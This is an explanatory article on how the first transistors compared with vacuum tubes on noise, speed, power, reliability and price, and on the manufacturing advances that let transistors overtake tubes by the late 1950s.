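# Early transistors and vacuum tubes: how a technology can be worse on most measures and still transform an industry

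## What vacuum tubes did and how transistors do the same job

A vacuum tube is a glass or metal device that amplifies or switches an electric current by controlling electrons that a heated electrode releases into a vacuum. A transistor does the same job inside a solid crystal, with no heater. Bell Telephone Laboratories (Bell Labs), the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, announced the transistor in the summer of 1948. Tubes then had about forty years of development behind them and were better on most of the measures engineers used. The first transistors were noisier, weaker, slower, more expensive and less reliable. Transistors still displaced tubes, and within about fifteen years they had transformed electronics.

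### Amplifying and switching

An amplifier uses a weak signal to control a stronger flow of power from a battery or the mains, so that the stronger flow rises and falls with the signal. A radio receiver needs an amplifier because the current a distant station produces in the antenna is far too weak to move a loudspeaker. Telephone companies also use amplifiers, called repeaters, at intervals along their lines because a voice signal fades as it travels along a wire.

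Switching is the extreme case, in which the control signal turns the flow fully on or off. A telephone exchange needs switches to connect one caller's line to another's, and in the 1940s it used relays, in which an electromagnet pulls metal contacts together. A radio transmitter that sends Morse code has to switch its output on and off. A digital computer consists largely of switches that set other switches. It also needs amplification, because a signal that weakened a little at each step would soon die out.

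For years the vacuum tube had been "the only flexible amplifier available", as Physics Today's *New Amplifier* (1948) put it. Long-distance telephony, film sound and commercial radio all depended on it. Commercial radio was worth more than a billion dollars in 1929, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How the First Transistor Worked*. A general-purpose technology is one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in those industries. The tube arguably qualifies, and the transistor has a stronger claim.

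### The triode

The simplest tube that amplifies is the triode, which has three electrodes in an airless bulb. One is the cathode, a wire or metal sleeve that an electric current heats until it releases electrons. Pure tungsten had to be white-hot to release enough of them. A coating of alkaline-earth oxides released enough at a dull red heat of about 700 to 750 °C (RCA, 1947). The freed electrons form a cloud around the cathode. Some distance away is the plate, which a battery or power supply holds at a positive voltage. Because electrons are negatively charged, the plate pulls them across the vacuum, and a current flows.

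The grid, a winding of wire with gaps wide enough for electrons to pass, sits between the cathode and the plate. A negative voltage on the grid pushes electrons back, so more electrons reach the plate as the grid becomes less negative. A negative grid collects hardly any electrons, so the signal that varies its voltage uses almost no power. If the voltage is negative enough, it stops the current, and the triode works as an open switch.

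*Introduction to Grid Bias*, a US Navy training text, gives an example in which the plate current runs through a 10,000-ohm resistor. With the grid at −3 volts, the current is 2.5 thousandths of an ampere and the voltage across the resistor (current times resistance) is 25 volts. Raising the grid to +3 volts raises the current to 10 thousandths of an ampere and the voltage to 100 volts, so a 6-volt change at the grid produces a 75-volt change across the resistor. The example is simplified, because practical circuits usually keep the grid below zero so that it draws no current.

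Gain is the ratio of output to input, so the voltage gain here is 75 ÷ 6, or 12.5. Engineers more often state the power gain in decibels (dB), which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of output power to input power. A power gain of 10 dB is a factor of 10, and 20 dB is a factor of 100. The scale is convenient because the gains of successive amplifiers multiply, so their values in decibels can simply be added. Two stages of 20 dB give 40 dB, a factor of 10,000.

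### The point-contact transistor

A transistor also needs mobile charges to control, but they come from within a crystal of a semiconductor such as germanium or silicon. Fink and Rockett (1948) wrote in *The Transistor*, an article in the trade magazine *Electronics*, that a metal has roughly one free electron for every atom, whereas a semiconductor has about one for every million atoms. Traces of impurity change that number a great deal. Each silicon or germanium atom bonds to its neighbors with four outer electrons. A phosphorus atom has five, and the spare one can move through the crystal and carry current. A crystal with extra electrons of this kind is n-type. A boron atom has only three, which leaves a gap in the bonds. An electron from a neighboring atom can fill the gap, but it leaves another gap where it came from, so the gap moves through the crystal much as a positive particle would.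 Physicists call the gap a hole, and a crystal that conducts mainly by holes is p-type.

John Bardeen and Walter Brattain built the first transistor at Bell Labs from a block of n-type germanium. Their 1948 paper, *The Transistor, A Semi-Conductor Triode*, describes two fine metal points that press on the top of the block, 0.005 to 0.025 centimeters apart, and a broad contact underneath. One point is the emitter, the other is the collector, and the broad contact is the base. A small positive voltage on the emitter, less than a volt, sends holes into the germanium. The collector has a much larger negative voltage but draws little current on its own, because a metal point on germanium conducts easily only in the opposite direction. The collector attracts the holes because they are positive, and their arrival also eases the flow of current between base and collector. As a result, a change in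 the emitter current changes the collector current by the same amount or up to about twice as much.

The power gain comes from the difference in resistance between the input and output circuits, as the radio amateurs' magazine QST (1948) explained. The input circuit has a resistance of around 100 ohms and the output circuit around 10,000. Power equals current squared times resistance, so if the same change of current flows through both, the output power is 10,000 ÷ 100, or 100 times, the input power, a gain of 20 dB. The name "transistor" is a contraction of "transfer resistor".

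It was less clear how the holes traveled. Bardeen and Brattain at first believed that the holes stayed in a very thin p-type layer at the surface. In February 1948 their colleague John Shive put the two points on opposite faces of a germanium wedge 0.01 centimeters thick, so that the path around the surface was far longer than the path through the crystal. The transistor still worked, so holes could cross the body of the crystal. As late as 1957 the engineer R. D. Middlebrook wrote that the point-contact device's operation was "not yet completely understood". Manufacturers improved the collector by driving a large current through it, but the results were hit-or-miss, and the historian Thomas Misa told IEEE Spectrum that they threw out the units that failed.

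### The junction transistor

William Shockley, who led the group in which Bardeen and Brattain worked, designed a transistor without point contacts. It relies on p-n junctions, which Sparks (1954), in *P-N Junctions and the Junction Transistor*, described as the boundaries between regions of a crystal that conduct in different ways. A junction passes current easily in one direction and hardly at all in the other. A junction transistor has two of them, one on each side of a thin middle layer called the base. In the n-p-n version, the base is p-type and lies between an n-type emitter and an n-type collector.

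A small positive voltage on the base, relative to the emitter, lets electrons cross the junction between them into the base. The base is p-type, so holes outnumber electrons there, and in a thick layer most of the electrons would fall into holes and stop carrying current. Because the base is thin, more than 97 percent reach the second junction first, and the collector's voltage sweeps them out. If 97 of every 100 cross, the other 3 leave through the base wire, so a change in the base current appears about 32 times as large at the collector. Removing the base voltage stops the flow, so the transistor also works as a switch.

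A transistor's parts correspond roughly to those of a triode. The emitter supplies the charges as the cathode does, the collector gathers them as the plate does, and the base controls the flow between them as the grid does. In his notebook on 24 December 1947, Bardeen likened one metal point to a cathode and the other to a plate.

### Noise and speed

An amplifier's quality depends on its noise as well as its gain. Every device adds random fluctuations to the signal, which a listener hears as hiss. The noise figure measures this added noise by comparing the ratio of signal power to noise power at the input with the same ratio at the output, in decibels. A perfect amplifier would have a noise figure of 0 dB, while a noise figure of 10 dB means the ratio at the output is a tenth of the ratio at the input. Further amplification does not restore the ratio, because the later stages amplify the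 noise too.

A transistor's speed depends on how long the charges take to cross. Fink and Rockett estimated that holes in the first transistors moved at about 100,000 centimeters a second and covered the 0.005 centimeters between the points in less than a ten-millionth of a second, which is the length of one cycle at 10 megahertz (10 million cycles a second). Some holes arrive later than others, so at such frequencies the peaks of the signal overlap the troughs and amplification falls. The cut-off frequency is the frequency at which current amplification has dropped to about 0.7 of its low-frequency value. A junction transistor that delivers 0.98 of its emitter current to the collector at low frequencies delivers only about 0.69 at its cut-off frequency. A thinner base shortens the crossing and raises the cut-off frequency.

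### Why Bell Labs wanted a replacement

Ian Ross, president of Bell Labs from 1979 to 1991, wrote in *The Foundation of the Silicon Age* (1997) that vacuum tube technology had "fully matured" by 1947. Factories were making many kinds of tube in high volume, and tubes and relays together seemed able to meet every foreseeable need. Mervin Kelly, the physicist who became research director of Bell Labs in 1936, developed some of the best tubes. His colleague John Pierce recalled in *Mervin Joe Kelly* (1975) that Kelly's group had raised the life of telephone repeater tubes from 1,000 to 80,000 hours, and that by 1933 its work had led to a 100,000-watt transmitting tube.

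Kelly nonetheless expected tubes and relays to hold the telephone system back. Relays were slow because each call had to wait for metal parts to move. When Shockley arrived in 1936, Kelly told him of the ideal of doing all telephone switching electronically instead of with metal contacts. Shockley described this in his Nobel lecture, *Transistor Technology Evokes New Physics*. Tubes could switch fast enough, but an exchange has to be ready at every hour, and a tube uses heater power even when no one is calling. In *The Transistor* (Bell Laboratories Record, 1958), Kelly put the cathode power of the most common tubes at 0.5 to 5 watts each, so 10,000 tubes would draw 5 to 50 kilowatts just to stay hot.

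His complaint about short life needs some qualification, since 80,000 hours is about nine years. Ordinary tubes tended to burn out after a couple of thousand hours, according to American Heritage's *1947 Fifty Years Ago*. Even with long-lived tubes, large systems have frequent failures. A system of 10,000 tubes that each last 80,000 hours loses one every eight hours on average, and ENIAC, the electronic computer unveiled in 1946, had more than 17,000 tubes. The easy gains also seem to have run out. Kelly at first favored more work on tubes, but changed his mind in the late 1930s after Bell Labs had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on improving them with little result, according to PBS's *Mervin Kelly*.

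### From the first device to the first junction

In the summer of 1945 Kelly set up a group to study semiconductors, with the long-term aim of replacing both the tube and the relay with a solid device. Its early attempts failed because electrons trapped at the surface of the crystal shielded the inside from the controlling voltage. *Minority Carriers and the First Two Transistors* (Riordan and Hoddeson, 1997) uses the laboratory notebooks to reconstruct what happened next. In November 1947 Brattain found that an electrolyte, a conducting liquid, could overcome the shielding. Within days he and Bardeen had used a drop of it to make a device that amplified power, though it responded poorly to fast signals. On 16 December they replaced the drop with two strips of gold foil pressed against germanium, and obtained power gain at frequencies up to 1,000 cycles a second. This was the first transistor,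 and its invention is usually dated to that day. They demonstrated it to Bell Labs executives on 23 December.

Bell Labs kept the device secret for six months while it prepared patents and studied possible uses, then announced it at a press conference in New York on 30 June 1948. Two German physicists near Paris, Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, had built a nearly identical transistor that same month without knowing of the American one.

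Shockley had by then worked out the theory of the junction transistor and had written down the essential design on 23 January 1948, but nobody could yet make one. Electrons had to cross the base without being lost, and they lasted 20 to 100 times longer in a single crystal than in the material the laboratory had been using, which was made of many small crystals. Shockley at first dismissed the chemist Gordon Teal's arguments for single crystals. Teal won modest support late in 1949, and in April 1950 he and Morgan Sparks grew a germanium crystal with the p-type layer already inside it, which gave the first practical junction transistor.

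The transistor that Bell Labs showed the press in 1948 was the point-contact kind, but the kind that later displaced the tube existed only on paper. Riordan and Hoddeson judge that the point-contact transistor had almost no commercial impact in its first decade. It was still used in hearing aids and telephone equipment, among other things, and stayed in production until 1966, partly because it was for a time faster than the alternatives.

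## How the first transistors measured up against vacuum tubes

The transistor that Bell Labs demonstrated in 1948 was a weak amplifier compared with a vacuum tube. Fink and Rockett, in *The Transistor*, gave it an average power gain of 20 dB, a factor of 100, and an output of 25 milliwatts. It drew 100 milliwatts, so its efficiency was 25 percent. A pair could deliver 50 milliwatts, but a transistor that delivered several watts did not look feasible. Dukat (1956), in *The Transistor in Industry*, took a power gain of about 1,000 as the standard set by tubes. Two tube stages with that gain would amplify a signal's power a millionfold, which would take three stages of the 1948 transistor.

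Engineers also could not simply replace a tube with a transistor. Transistors had low input resistance and high output resistance, the opposite of what was usual in tubes, so engineers had to redesign the circuits that pass a signal from one stage to the next. Bell Labs did demonstrate a radio with eleven transistors and no tubes, which received local stations and fed 25 milliwatts to its loudspeaker.

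In *Present Status of Transistor Development* (1952), Jack Morton, who directed transistor development at Bell Labs, reviewed progress after four years. His baseline was the Type A, the first transistor to go into manufacture, as it stood in September 1949. He also reported on junction transistors, which Bell Labs had announced the year before with gains of 40 to 50 dB per stage (*The Junction Transistor*, Bell Laboratories Record, 1951). Frank Dukat, who managed transistor engineering at the manufacturer Raytheon, surveyed the commercial types of 1956. Their figures compare as follows, with a blank where there is no figure from the period.

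| Measure | Vacuum tube | Transistor, 1948–49 | Transistor, 1951–52 | Transistor, 1955–56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise figure at 1,000 cycles a second | | Morton: 60 dB | Morton: 40–45 dB point-contact, 10–20 dB junction | Dukat: one preamplifier 6 dB quieter than its tube equivalent |
| Highest useful frequency | Dukat: 200 MHz, with much reduced performance | Fink and Rockett: about 10 MHz | Morton: 24 MHz in a laboratory amplifier | Dukat: cut-off of 30–40 MHz in fast types |
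| Power output | Pierce: 100,000 W from a transmitting tube | Fink and Rockett: 0.025 W | Morton: 2 W in the laboratory | Dukat: about 3 W in a car radio |
| Voltage | Kelly, in *The Transistor* (1958): usually 100 V | Morton: at least 30 V | Morton: from 2–6 V point-contact, 0.2–1 V junction | Dukat: 14 V in a car radio; fast types fail near 10 V |
| Upper temperature in use | | | Morton: 70–80 °C | Dukat: about 65 °C germanium, 135 °C silicon |
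| Spread between units | Morton: ±20–25% | Morton: 4 to 1 in current gain, 7 to 1 in collector resistance | Morton: ±20% and ±30% | |
| Working life | American Heritage: about 2,000 hours | Morton: 10,000 hours, estimated | Morton: over 70,000 hours, estimated | Dukat: over three years in hearing aids |
| Price | Dukat: a fraction of a transistor's | Fink and Rockett: $0.53–1.20, expected | Dukat: over $8 (1953) | Dukat: $3.36 on average |
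| Size | Morton: 1 cubic inch (miniature type) | Morton: 1/50 cubic inch | Morton: 1/2,000 point-contact, 1/500 junction | |
| Power drawn | Kelly, in *The Transistor* (1958): 0.5–5 W for the cathode alone | Fink and Rockett: 0.1 W | Morton: from 2–10 mW point-contact, 0.01–0.1 mW junction | Dukat: 7 W in a car-radio output stage |
| Warm-up | Bell Laboratories Record: some delay | Fink and Rockett: none | Bell Laboratories Record: none | |
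| Ruggedness | | | Morton: unchanged by a shock of 20,000 g | |

Morton took the 1952 figures from several types of transistor, so together they overstate how well any one type performed. He warned that no single type did well on every measure, and the quiet types were slow while the fast ones were noisy.

### Noise

Fink and Rockett wrote only that the transistor was appreciably noisier than a vacuum triode. Morton gave the Type A a noise figure of 60 dB, which means its signal-to-noise ratio was a million times worse at the output than at the input.

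In 1952, engineers at General Electric measured the noise of both kinds of transistor at 1,000 cycles a second. Their point-contact units had noise figures of about 50 dB, and their junction units had figures as low as 10 dB. Those are ratios of 100,000 and 10, so the point-contact units were about ten thousand times as noisy as the best junction units. The size of the gap depends on which transistors are compared. Bell Laboratories Record put the improvement at a thousandfold, while Morton's oldest point-contact type and his best junction type are 50 dB apart, a factor of 100,000.

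Whether a transistor's noise mattered depended on the strength of the signal. The General Electric engineers calculated that, for a signal of one hundred-millionth of a watt covering 50 to 5,000 cycles per second, the first stage of the amplifier can have a noise figure of at most 48 dB if the noise is to be 10,000 times weaker than the signal. A typical point-contact transistor is slightly above that limit, and a good junction transistor is 38 dB below it. If the signal is a hundred times stronger, the limit rises to 68 dB and even the Type A is quiet enough. Noise in later stages matters little because the signal reaching them is usually already strong.

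Morton reported that the noise figure fell by about 11 dB for every tenfold rise in frequency, so a transistor with 50 dB at 1,000 cycles per second would have about 28 dB at 100,000. The transistor was therefore noisiest at audible frequencies, where people would hear the noise as hiss.

Even a noiseless tube would have been only ten times quieter than a 10 dB junction transistor, though 100,000 times quieter than a 50 dB point-contact one. By 1956, transistors could be quieter than tubes. Dukat found that a two-transistor preamplifier for a record player had four times (6 dB) the signal-to-noise ratio of one built around the 6SC7, a common audio tube. The transistors also had no hum and no microphonics, the unwanted signals that a tube produces when its electrodes vibrate. He added that the circuit put the tube at a disadvantage, and that transistors were not always quieter.

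### Speed, power and heat

The 10 MHz limit of 1948 was high enough for sound, television picture signals and the lower radio frequencies, but too low for the very high frequencies that television stations broadcast on. The first junction transistors had a lower limit. According to Bell Laboratories Record, they gave their full gain only up to a few thousand cycles a second, though circuit designers could extend the range to a million cycles a second by giving up some of the gain.

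A transistor's cut-off frequency also overstates the range in which it is useful. In the connection that gives the most amplification, the signal enters at the base, and the gain depends on the small difference between the emitter and collector currents. A slight lag in one current changes that difference, so in a transistor that passes 98 percent of the emitter's current to the collector, the gain starts to fall at roughly 2 percent of the cut-off frequency. A transistor with a 5 MHz cut-off begins to lose current gain at about 100 kHz. Dukat's rule of thumb was that a transistor could approach the power gain of a tube only up to a fifth of its cut-off frequency. By that rule, the main amplifying stages of a household radio, which work at 455 kHz, needed transistors with a cut-off of 2 to 2.5 MHz, and many commercial transistors had reached that by 1956. A television receiver's first amplifier,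 at 200 MHz, would have needed a cut-off of 1,000 MHz, although tubes performed so poorly at 200 MHz that a transistor with a lower cut-off might have competed.

Faster transistors also withstood less voltage, because their bases were thin. As the collector voltage rises, a region without mobile charges spreads from the collector junction into the base. If it reaches the emitter, the transistor becomes a short circuit and can be destroyed. Dukat put the voltage at which this happens at around 10 volts for types with a cut-off frequency of 30 to 40 MHz.

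Output power grew from 25 milliwatts to 2 watts in Morton's laboratory models. By 1956 a single transistor could drive a car radio's loudspeaker, and RCA Laboratories' *Transistors I* (1956) included a paper on a 20-watt audio amplifier. Twenty watts was ample for a living room but far less than transmitting tubes could deliver.

Morton considered sensitivity to heat the transistor's most serious reliability problem. When a Type A warmed to 80 °C, its collector resistance fell to between 20 and 30 percent of the room-temperature value, while its current gain rose by 20 to 30 percent. Power gain is roughly proportional to the collector resistance times the square of the current gain, so the transistor lost between half and 70 percent of its power gain. In junction transistors, the problem was instead the small current that leaks through the collector when the emitter is idle. It started very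 low but grew by about 10 percent for each degree, or a factor of 45 over 40 degrees. Dukat's practical temperature limit for germanium in 1956 was no higher than Morton's in 1952. Silicon transistors worked at much higher temperatures, but they cost more, and Dukat judged germanium better in every other respect.

### Units that differed, drifted and failed

Morton named three general faults in the early transistors: poor reproducibility, poor reliability and poor "designability". Transistors that were supposed to be identical differed widely, and many changed suddenly for no known reason. By poor designability, he meant that engineers could not yet use the theory to make a transistor with the characteristics a particular circuit needed.

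Early transistors of the same type varied so much that it was hard to design circuits for them. Among Type A transistors the current gain varied by 4 to 1 and the collector resistance by 7 to 1. Because power gain is proportional to the collector resistance and to the square of the current gain, a transistor with the highest values of both would have 4 × 4 × 7, or 112, times the power gain of one with the lowest. That difference is about 20 dB, as much as the average transistor's entire gain. About half of Type A transistors also oscillated, producing a signal of their own, when their terminals were short-circuited. By 1952 the corresponding spread in power gain was about 4 to 1, and Morton judged the new point-contact types to be as uniform as well-controlled tubes.

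In *Sic Transit Transistor*, published in Invention & Technology, the historian Robert Friedel describes some of the stranger behavior of early transistors. Engineers spoke of a "wishing in" effect, because testers could do little but hope that a finished transistor would work. They also described a "friendly" effect, in which a transistor connected to an oscilloscope, which displays electrical signals on a screen, responded to a wave of the hand. The devices were easy to overload, damage and contaminate.

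At first only about 20 percent of the transistors made were usable, Friedel wrote. Junction transistors had even lower yields at first. According to a note by the Southwest Museum of Engineering, Communications and Computation (SMECC) in its reprint of the Bell Laboratories Record article, a Bell Labs status report gave a yield of 6 percent for the M1752, the junction type in Morton's comparisons. Engineers told the museum that this was normal for an early development report, or better than some. Companies outside Bell Labs also had little information about how to make transistors. In April 1949 the missile and electronics company Hughes hired Sanford Barnes to copy Bell Labs' point-contact transistors, and according to SMECC's *Duplicating Ma Bell's Cooking* his only guide was a two-paragraph description of the process in a published article.

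Fink and Rockett had expected transistors to cost no more to make than germanium diodes, simpler crystal devices that sold in bulk for 53 cents each. But hearing-aid makers were paying over $8 per transistor in 1953. In the industry sales figures that Dukat printed, the average transistor price for 1955 was $3.36, still several times the price of a tube.

The early transistor has been judged too harshly on lifetime. By September 1949 Bell Labs had run a batch of Type A transistors for 4,000 hours and would not estimate an average life beyond 10,000. By 1952 the same batch had run for about 20,000 hours, and the estimate had risen to more than 70,000. Morton counted a transistor as failed when it had lost half its gain. He assumed that the survivors fail at a constant rate, so a half-life of 70,000 hours implies that about 18 percent of the batch had already failed. The estimate was an extrapolation,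 but an ordinary tube lasted only a couple of thousand hours, far less than the batch had already run.

Dukat pointed out that a tube wears out mainly while it is operating, whereas chemical reactions continue inside a transistor from the day it is sealed, whether or not it is used. Early plastic cases let in moisture. Some of the sealed metal cases that followed leaked, and others trapped contaminants that slowly ruined the crystal. Transistors could therefore have a long average life and still be a risky choice for a machine in which every unit had to work properly.

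### Where the transistor already led

The transistor's clearest advantage was that it used less power. Bell Labs ran one junction transistor as an oscillator on 6 millionths of an ampere at a tenth of a volt, or 0.6 millionths of a watt. Bell Laboratories Record compared this with the watt or more needed to heat the cathode of an ordinary receiving tube. The comparison favors the transistor, because the oscillator was built to show how little power would keep it going and did no useful work.

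In *Transistors*, a progress report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Adler, Boisvert and colleagues set out to convert parts of a 70-watt army receiver to transistors, and expected to save 40 watts. Their first audio amplifier used point-contact transistors and drew only 0.55 watts, but it delivered 100 milliwatts where the specification called for 200. They thought junction transistors could meet the specification but could not get enough of them.

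Accounts differ on how small the first transistor was compared with vacuum tubes. Fink and Rockett called it smaller than a subminiature tube, the smallest class on sale, while Friedel wrote that it was not much smaller than some of the miniature tubes made for the military. The difference is smaller than it seems, because a caption in Fink and Rockett's article compares the transistor with "most subminiature vacuum tubes", which allows for exceptions. The comparison also depends on whether one measures the crystal or its case. Even in 1958, Kelly wrote in *The Transistor* that the working part was one to five times the size of a pinhead, while the cases ranged from a fifth of the size of the smallest tube to its full size.

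Transistors saved even less space in a finished product. In the same review, R. L. Wallace, who had worked on transistor circuits at Bell Labs from the start, recalled that tubes took up only a small part of the volume of a radio or a telephone repeater, so replacing them with transistors made little difference to its size unless the other components shrank too.

Most of the evidence on ruggedness dates from after the first models. Morton had no shock or vibration figures for 1949. By 1952 point-contact transistors survived shocks of 20,000 g (20,000 times the acceleration of gravity) with no electrical change. Bell Labs claimed that its transistors held up to shock and vibration better than any known tube. That may well have been true of ordinary tubes, but Friedel notes that engineers had built special tubes during the war that could withstand being fired from a gun inside a shell.

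### Counting the measures

The transistor of 1948–49 was clearly behind the vacuum tube on six of the twelve measures in the table: noise, frequency, power output, temperature, uniformity and, once it was set, price. It was ahead on size, power drawn and warm-up. Its ruggedness was untested. Its reliability was poor in the sense of steady behavior but probably good in the sense of long life. Its low voltage suited battery-powered equipment but was a handicap where a large output signal was needed.

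The first transistors were worse on six of the twelve measures listed, so "worse on most measures" is a slight exaggeration. Adding gain, on which tubes also led, makes it seven of thirteen, and the phrase becomes true. The result can easily change with how the advantages are counted. Transistors drew less power and needed no warm-up because they had no heater, and a critic could count these as one advantage while a supporter could split them into several. The phrase fairly describes what a designer of ordinary radios would have seen in 1948, but as a general verdict it depends too much on who draws up the list.

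Morton instead judged transistors by use. For equipment that handles pulses, at rates up to one or two million a second, he thought transistors in 1952 performed essentially as well as tubes and used far less space and power. He reached nearly the same view for continuous signals below 1 MHz, mainly because of the junction transistor. Between 1 and 100 MHz, tubes were better on every measure of performance except perhaps noise and bandwidth, so a designer would choose transistors only if small size or reliability was very important.

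Failing on a single measure can also rule a device out, even if it does well on the others. Dukat's example was the video amplifier, which drives a television's picture tube and has to amplify a band 3.5 MHz wide. For a given tube or transistor, voltage gain multiplied by bandwidth is roughly constant. For the 6AU6, a common tube, the product is 40 MHz, which allows a gain of about 11 per stage at that bandwidth. At least one transistor matched that in 1956. But a 21-inch picture tube needs a signal that swings by more than 100 volts, and no commercial transistor fast enough for the job could withstand that voltage.

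## Why transistors improved faster than tubes

Most of the early transistor's faults came from how it was made. Type A transistors all worked on the same principle, yet the best could have about a hundred times the power gain of the worst, so the principle was not what limited the worst ones. Over the next twelve years, engineers learned to purify the crystal, make its critical layer thinner and keep moisture away from it. The junction transistor became faster, steadier and cheaper while still working much as Shockley had described in 1948.

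Better manufacturing could not remove two of the transistor's faults. Germanium leaks current when it is warm, and a thin base makes a transistor faster but lowers the voltage it can withstand. Engineers got around the leakage by switching to silicon, and eased the conflict between speed and voltage by changing where the impurities lay in the crystal. Nobody found a practical way around the tube's most basic fault, its heated cathode.

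### Speed and the thickness of the base

A tube's plate pulls electrons across, but the base of a simple junction transistor contains almost no electric field, so charges cross it by diffusion, the random motion that spreads ink through still water. The distance a diffusing particle covers grows with the square root of time, so crossing a base twice as thick takes four times as long.

Holes from the emitter take an average time of W²/2D to cross an n-type base of thickness W, where D is the diffusion constant, which measures how fast the holes spread, in square centimeters per second. To derive this, let p be the concentration of holes at the emitter's edge of the base. The concentration falls in a straight line to nearly zero at the other edge, where the collector sweeps away every hole that arrives. The average concentration is therefore p/2, so each square centimeter of base holds pW/2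 holes. The flow across that square centimeter is D times the slope of the line, or Dp/W holes per second. Dividing the number of holes in the base by the flow out of it gives the average time a hole spends there, W²/2D.

A signal that varies slowly compared with this time passes through almost unchanged, while a faster one blurs. If the base responded like a single capacitor charging through a resistor, the cut-off frequency would be 1 divided by 2π times the crossing time, or 0.32 D/W². The true figure is a little higher. In 1956 Macdonald, in *Solution of a Transistor Transient Response Problem*, gave it as 2.434 D/W² radians per second for a transistor that loses no charges in the base. Dividing by 2π converts this to cycles per second:

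cut-off frequency ≈ 0.39 × D ÷ W²

For holes in germanium at room temperature, the diffusion constant D is about 49 square centimeters per second. A base 25 micrometers thick (0.0025 centimeters, about a third of the width of a hair) therefore gives a cut-off frequency of about 3 MHz. Making the base ten times thinner, 2.5 micrometers, raises the cut-off a hundredfold, to about 300 MHz. Tubes gain less from finer construction. The voltage sets the electrons' speed, so halving the gap between the electrodes at a given voltage only halves the crossing time.

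Real transistors were slower than the formula predicts because it leaves out every delay except the crossing of the base. According to Ross, manufacturers using the older methods eventually made bases as thin as 10 micrometers and reached nearly 10 MHz, compared with a predicted 19 MHz. A 1954 transistor with a base about 1 micrometer thick reached 500 MHz, compared with a predicted 1,900 MHz. Making the base ten times thinner had still raised the speed about fiftyfold.

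### Speed against voltage

The voltage a transistor can withstand also depends on the square of the base thickness. A region without mobile charges spreads from the collector junction, and its width is proportional to the square root of the voltage. If the base is half as thick, this region reaches the emitter at a quarter of the voltage, while the cut-off frequency is four times as high. For a given base material, the product of cut-off frequency and breakdown voltage therefore stays roughly constant.

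Multiplying Dukat's figures of 30 to 40 MHz and 10 volts gives about 350. If that product stayed the same, a 3 MHz transistor could withstand over 100 volts, but a 300 MHz one would fail at little more than 1 volt. The television video amplifier of 1956 needed about 40 MHz and over 100 volts, a product of at least 4,000, so no thickness would have met both requirements.

The region spread into the base because it expands mostly into whichever side of the junction has fewer impurities, which in the transistors of the early 1950s was the base. Manufacturers could have reduced the spread by adding impurities to the base, but then more of the emitter's current would have been charges flowing the wrong way, from base to emitter, and the gain would have fallen.

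The diffused-base transistor reversed the arrangement. The manufacturer heats a p-type chip in a vapor of n-type impurity, which diffuses into the surface and turns a thin layer into the base. The rest of the chip becomes the collector. Because the base has more impurities than the collector, the region without mobile charges spreads mainly into the collector, so the base can be thin without making the breakdown voltage very low. The impurity concentration also falls with depth, which creates an electric field that pushes the holes toward the collector. Dukat estimated that this field raised the cut-off frequency about fivefold for a given base thickness.

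A collector with few impurities resists the current, and this resistance, together with the capacitance of the collector junction, slows the transistor. Ross wrote that engineers at Bell Labs published a remedy in 1960. They grew a thin layer of lightly doped crystal (crystal with few added impurities) on a heavily doped one, so the current met high resistance only for a short distance.

### From purer crystals to the planar process

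Transistors need germanium that is pure to about one part in a billion. Chemical tests in 1956 could not detect impurities at that level, so manufacturers measured the electrical resistance along a refined bar and cut off the parts that failed. They purified the germanium mainly by zone refining, which William Pfann developed at Bell Labs. A heater moves slowly along the bar, melting a narrow band. Most impurities stay in the liquid as the crystal refreezes behind it, so the molten band carries them to the end, and each pass leaves the bar purer. Zone refining reduced a major cause of variation between transistors, since impurities change how the crystal conducts and can trap charges that should cross the base.

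The grown-junction transistor of 1950 had predictable electrical behavior, but it was hard to manufacture. Its makers added impurities to the melt while they pulled the crystal from it, so that a p-type layer formed inside n-type material. Each transistor used a lot of expensive crystal, and a worker had to find the thin base under a microscope and touch a gold wire to it.

In 1952 John Saby of General Electric announced the alloy transistor, which avoided both problems. Workers placed dots of indium on opposite sides of a thin slice of n-type germanium and heated it until the indium dissolved some of the germanium and left a p-type region on each side. One slice held many pairs of dots, and most of the crystal was usable. Ross called it the first transistor that companies could readily manufacture. Power transistors needed a further change because their gain fell at high currents. Mixing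 a little gallium into the indium put more impurity into the emitter, and Dukat reported that this produced power gains of up to 1,000.

The alloy method controlled base thickness poorly, because the base was whatever remained between two much deeper regions. If a slice is 100 micrometers thick and the indium penetrates 45 micrometers from each side, the base is 10 micrometers thick. An error of up to 2 micrometers on each side, less than 5 percent of the depth, gives a base of 6 to 14 micrometers. Cut-off frequency is inversely proportional to the square of base thickness, so the fastest of these transistors has over five times the cut-off frequency of the slowest.

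Moisture was a separate problem, which was embarrassing because enthusiasts had praised the transistor for having nothing in it to wear out. Manufacturers began baking transistors in a vacuum or dry gas, then sealing them in metal cases instead of plastic ones, using the tube industry's metal-to-glass seals. Ross judged these methods unscientific, but they brought the failure rate of germanium transistors below one per 100 million hours of use. At that rate, a machine with 10,000 transistors would lose one about every fourteen months, compared with one every eight hours for the same number of Bell Labs' long-lived tubes.

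Heat was harder to deal with. In any semiconductor, heat frees some electrons from their bonds, and this lets charge leak through the collector junction. Freeing an electron takes 0.67 electron volts in germanium and 1.1 in silicon. Because the number of freed electrons depends exponentially on this energy, silicon at room temperature has a few thousand times fewer than germanium. But silicon melts at 1,415 °C, compared with 937 °C for germanium, and when molten it reacts with the quartz crucibles that held germanium safely. In 1953 Henry Theuerer of Bell Labs found a way to refine silicon without a crucible, by melting a short band in an upright rod and letting surface tension hold the liquid in place.

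Gordon Teal, who had moved from Bell Labs to Texas Instruments, made the first silicon transistor by the grown-junction method in 1954. The company announced commercial production on 10 May, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on May 10th*. Teal demonstrated silicon's heat tolerance by dipping transistors in hot oil, where the germanium ones failed and the silicon ones kept working. Radiomuseum's *First Silicon Transistors* quotes *Fortune* magazine's judgment that Texas Instruments had no effective competition in silicon until 1958.

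Diffusing impurities into the crystal to form the base solved the problem of thickness. Charles Lee of Bell Labs made the first diffused germanium transistor in 1954, and a diffused silicon transistor with a cut-off frequency of 120 MHz followed in 1955. *A High-Frequency Diffused Base Germanium Transistor* (1956) reported layers slightly less than 1 micrometer thick, with good control over both their depth and the amount of impurity in them. This control is possible because diffusion is slow. Impurity atoms also move at random, so the depth grows with the square root of the heating time, and a 10 percent error in time changes the depth by only about 5 percent.

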